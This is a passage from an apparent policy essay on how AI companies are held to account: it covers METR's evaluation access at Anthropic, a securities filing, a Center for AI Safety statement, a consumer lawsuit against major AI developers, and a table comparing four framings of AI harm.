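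In EU disputes over credit scores, a regulator or court decides how much of a company's trade secrets a customer can see. Anthropic, by contrast, made its own decision about which of METR's evidence to make public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. With a subpoena, a congressional committee could read the full evidence in private without needing Anthropic's invitation.

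METR's work nevertheless had some effect. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this judgment on what it expected from future models. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law lets investors sue over misleading statements in such a filing. The filing therefore made Anthropic answerable to a forum with real power, though that forum exists to protect investors' money.

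METR was not looking for discrimination or wrongful refusals, so its findings don't help someone like Ana, but the kind of access it had could. An independent team with eleven weeks inside Workday, or inside the vendor that scored Ana, could learn more about the company's errors than most of the outside auditors did in the earlier cases.

### A public statement and a consumer lawsuit

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that its signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, from safety researchers as well as people who want faster AI development.

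Pinker and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, both signed the statement. People who disagree about the odds of extinction can evidently agree that a company should keep its word. Whether it has done so is also easier to judge than the risk itself, because anyone can compare a company's promises with its later policy. The statement can't force Anthropic to act, but it appeared while the company was trying to attract investors, when bad publicity was likely to hurt it more than usual.

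On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

Consumer law suits the plaintiffs' aim of preventing extinction better than a claim for damages, because a Californian court can order a business to stop an unfair practice. They must still establish standing, which under the state's unfair-competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to counter the practice.

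The judge would then have to decide, with little guidance from earlier cases, whether building a powerful model is unfair to consumers. An order would also bind only the companies in the lawsuit, so their competitors could carry on.

The executives' warnings are useful evidence because a company can hardly dismiss a danger that its own chief executive has described. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". But if these warnings help plaintiffs win, company lawyers will advise executives to stop making them, and the public will learn less about the risks. Vendors have a similar reason not to test their hiring tools for bias.

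The four framings lead to different demands:

| | Present harms | Sudden catastrophe | Accumulating harms | Normal technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Unfair refusals, false debts, exploited workers | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Weakened institutions that collapse in a later crisis | Accidents, misuse and inequality |
| Timing | Already happening | Possibly soon, with little time to react | Gradual, then sudden | Over decades, as organisations adopt AI |
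| Evidence | Audits, case files and testimony | Tests of models, data from inside companies and forecasts | Trends across many parts of society | Records of actual use and the history of earlier technologies |
| Forum | Courts, regulators, ombudsmen and the people affected | A body that can inspect and stop a developer before release | Several regulators working together | Existing courts and regulators |
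| Remedy | Correction, compensation or a changed system | A pause, or conditions on training and release | Early action on present harms and stronger institutions | Better defences and gradual regulation |
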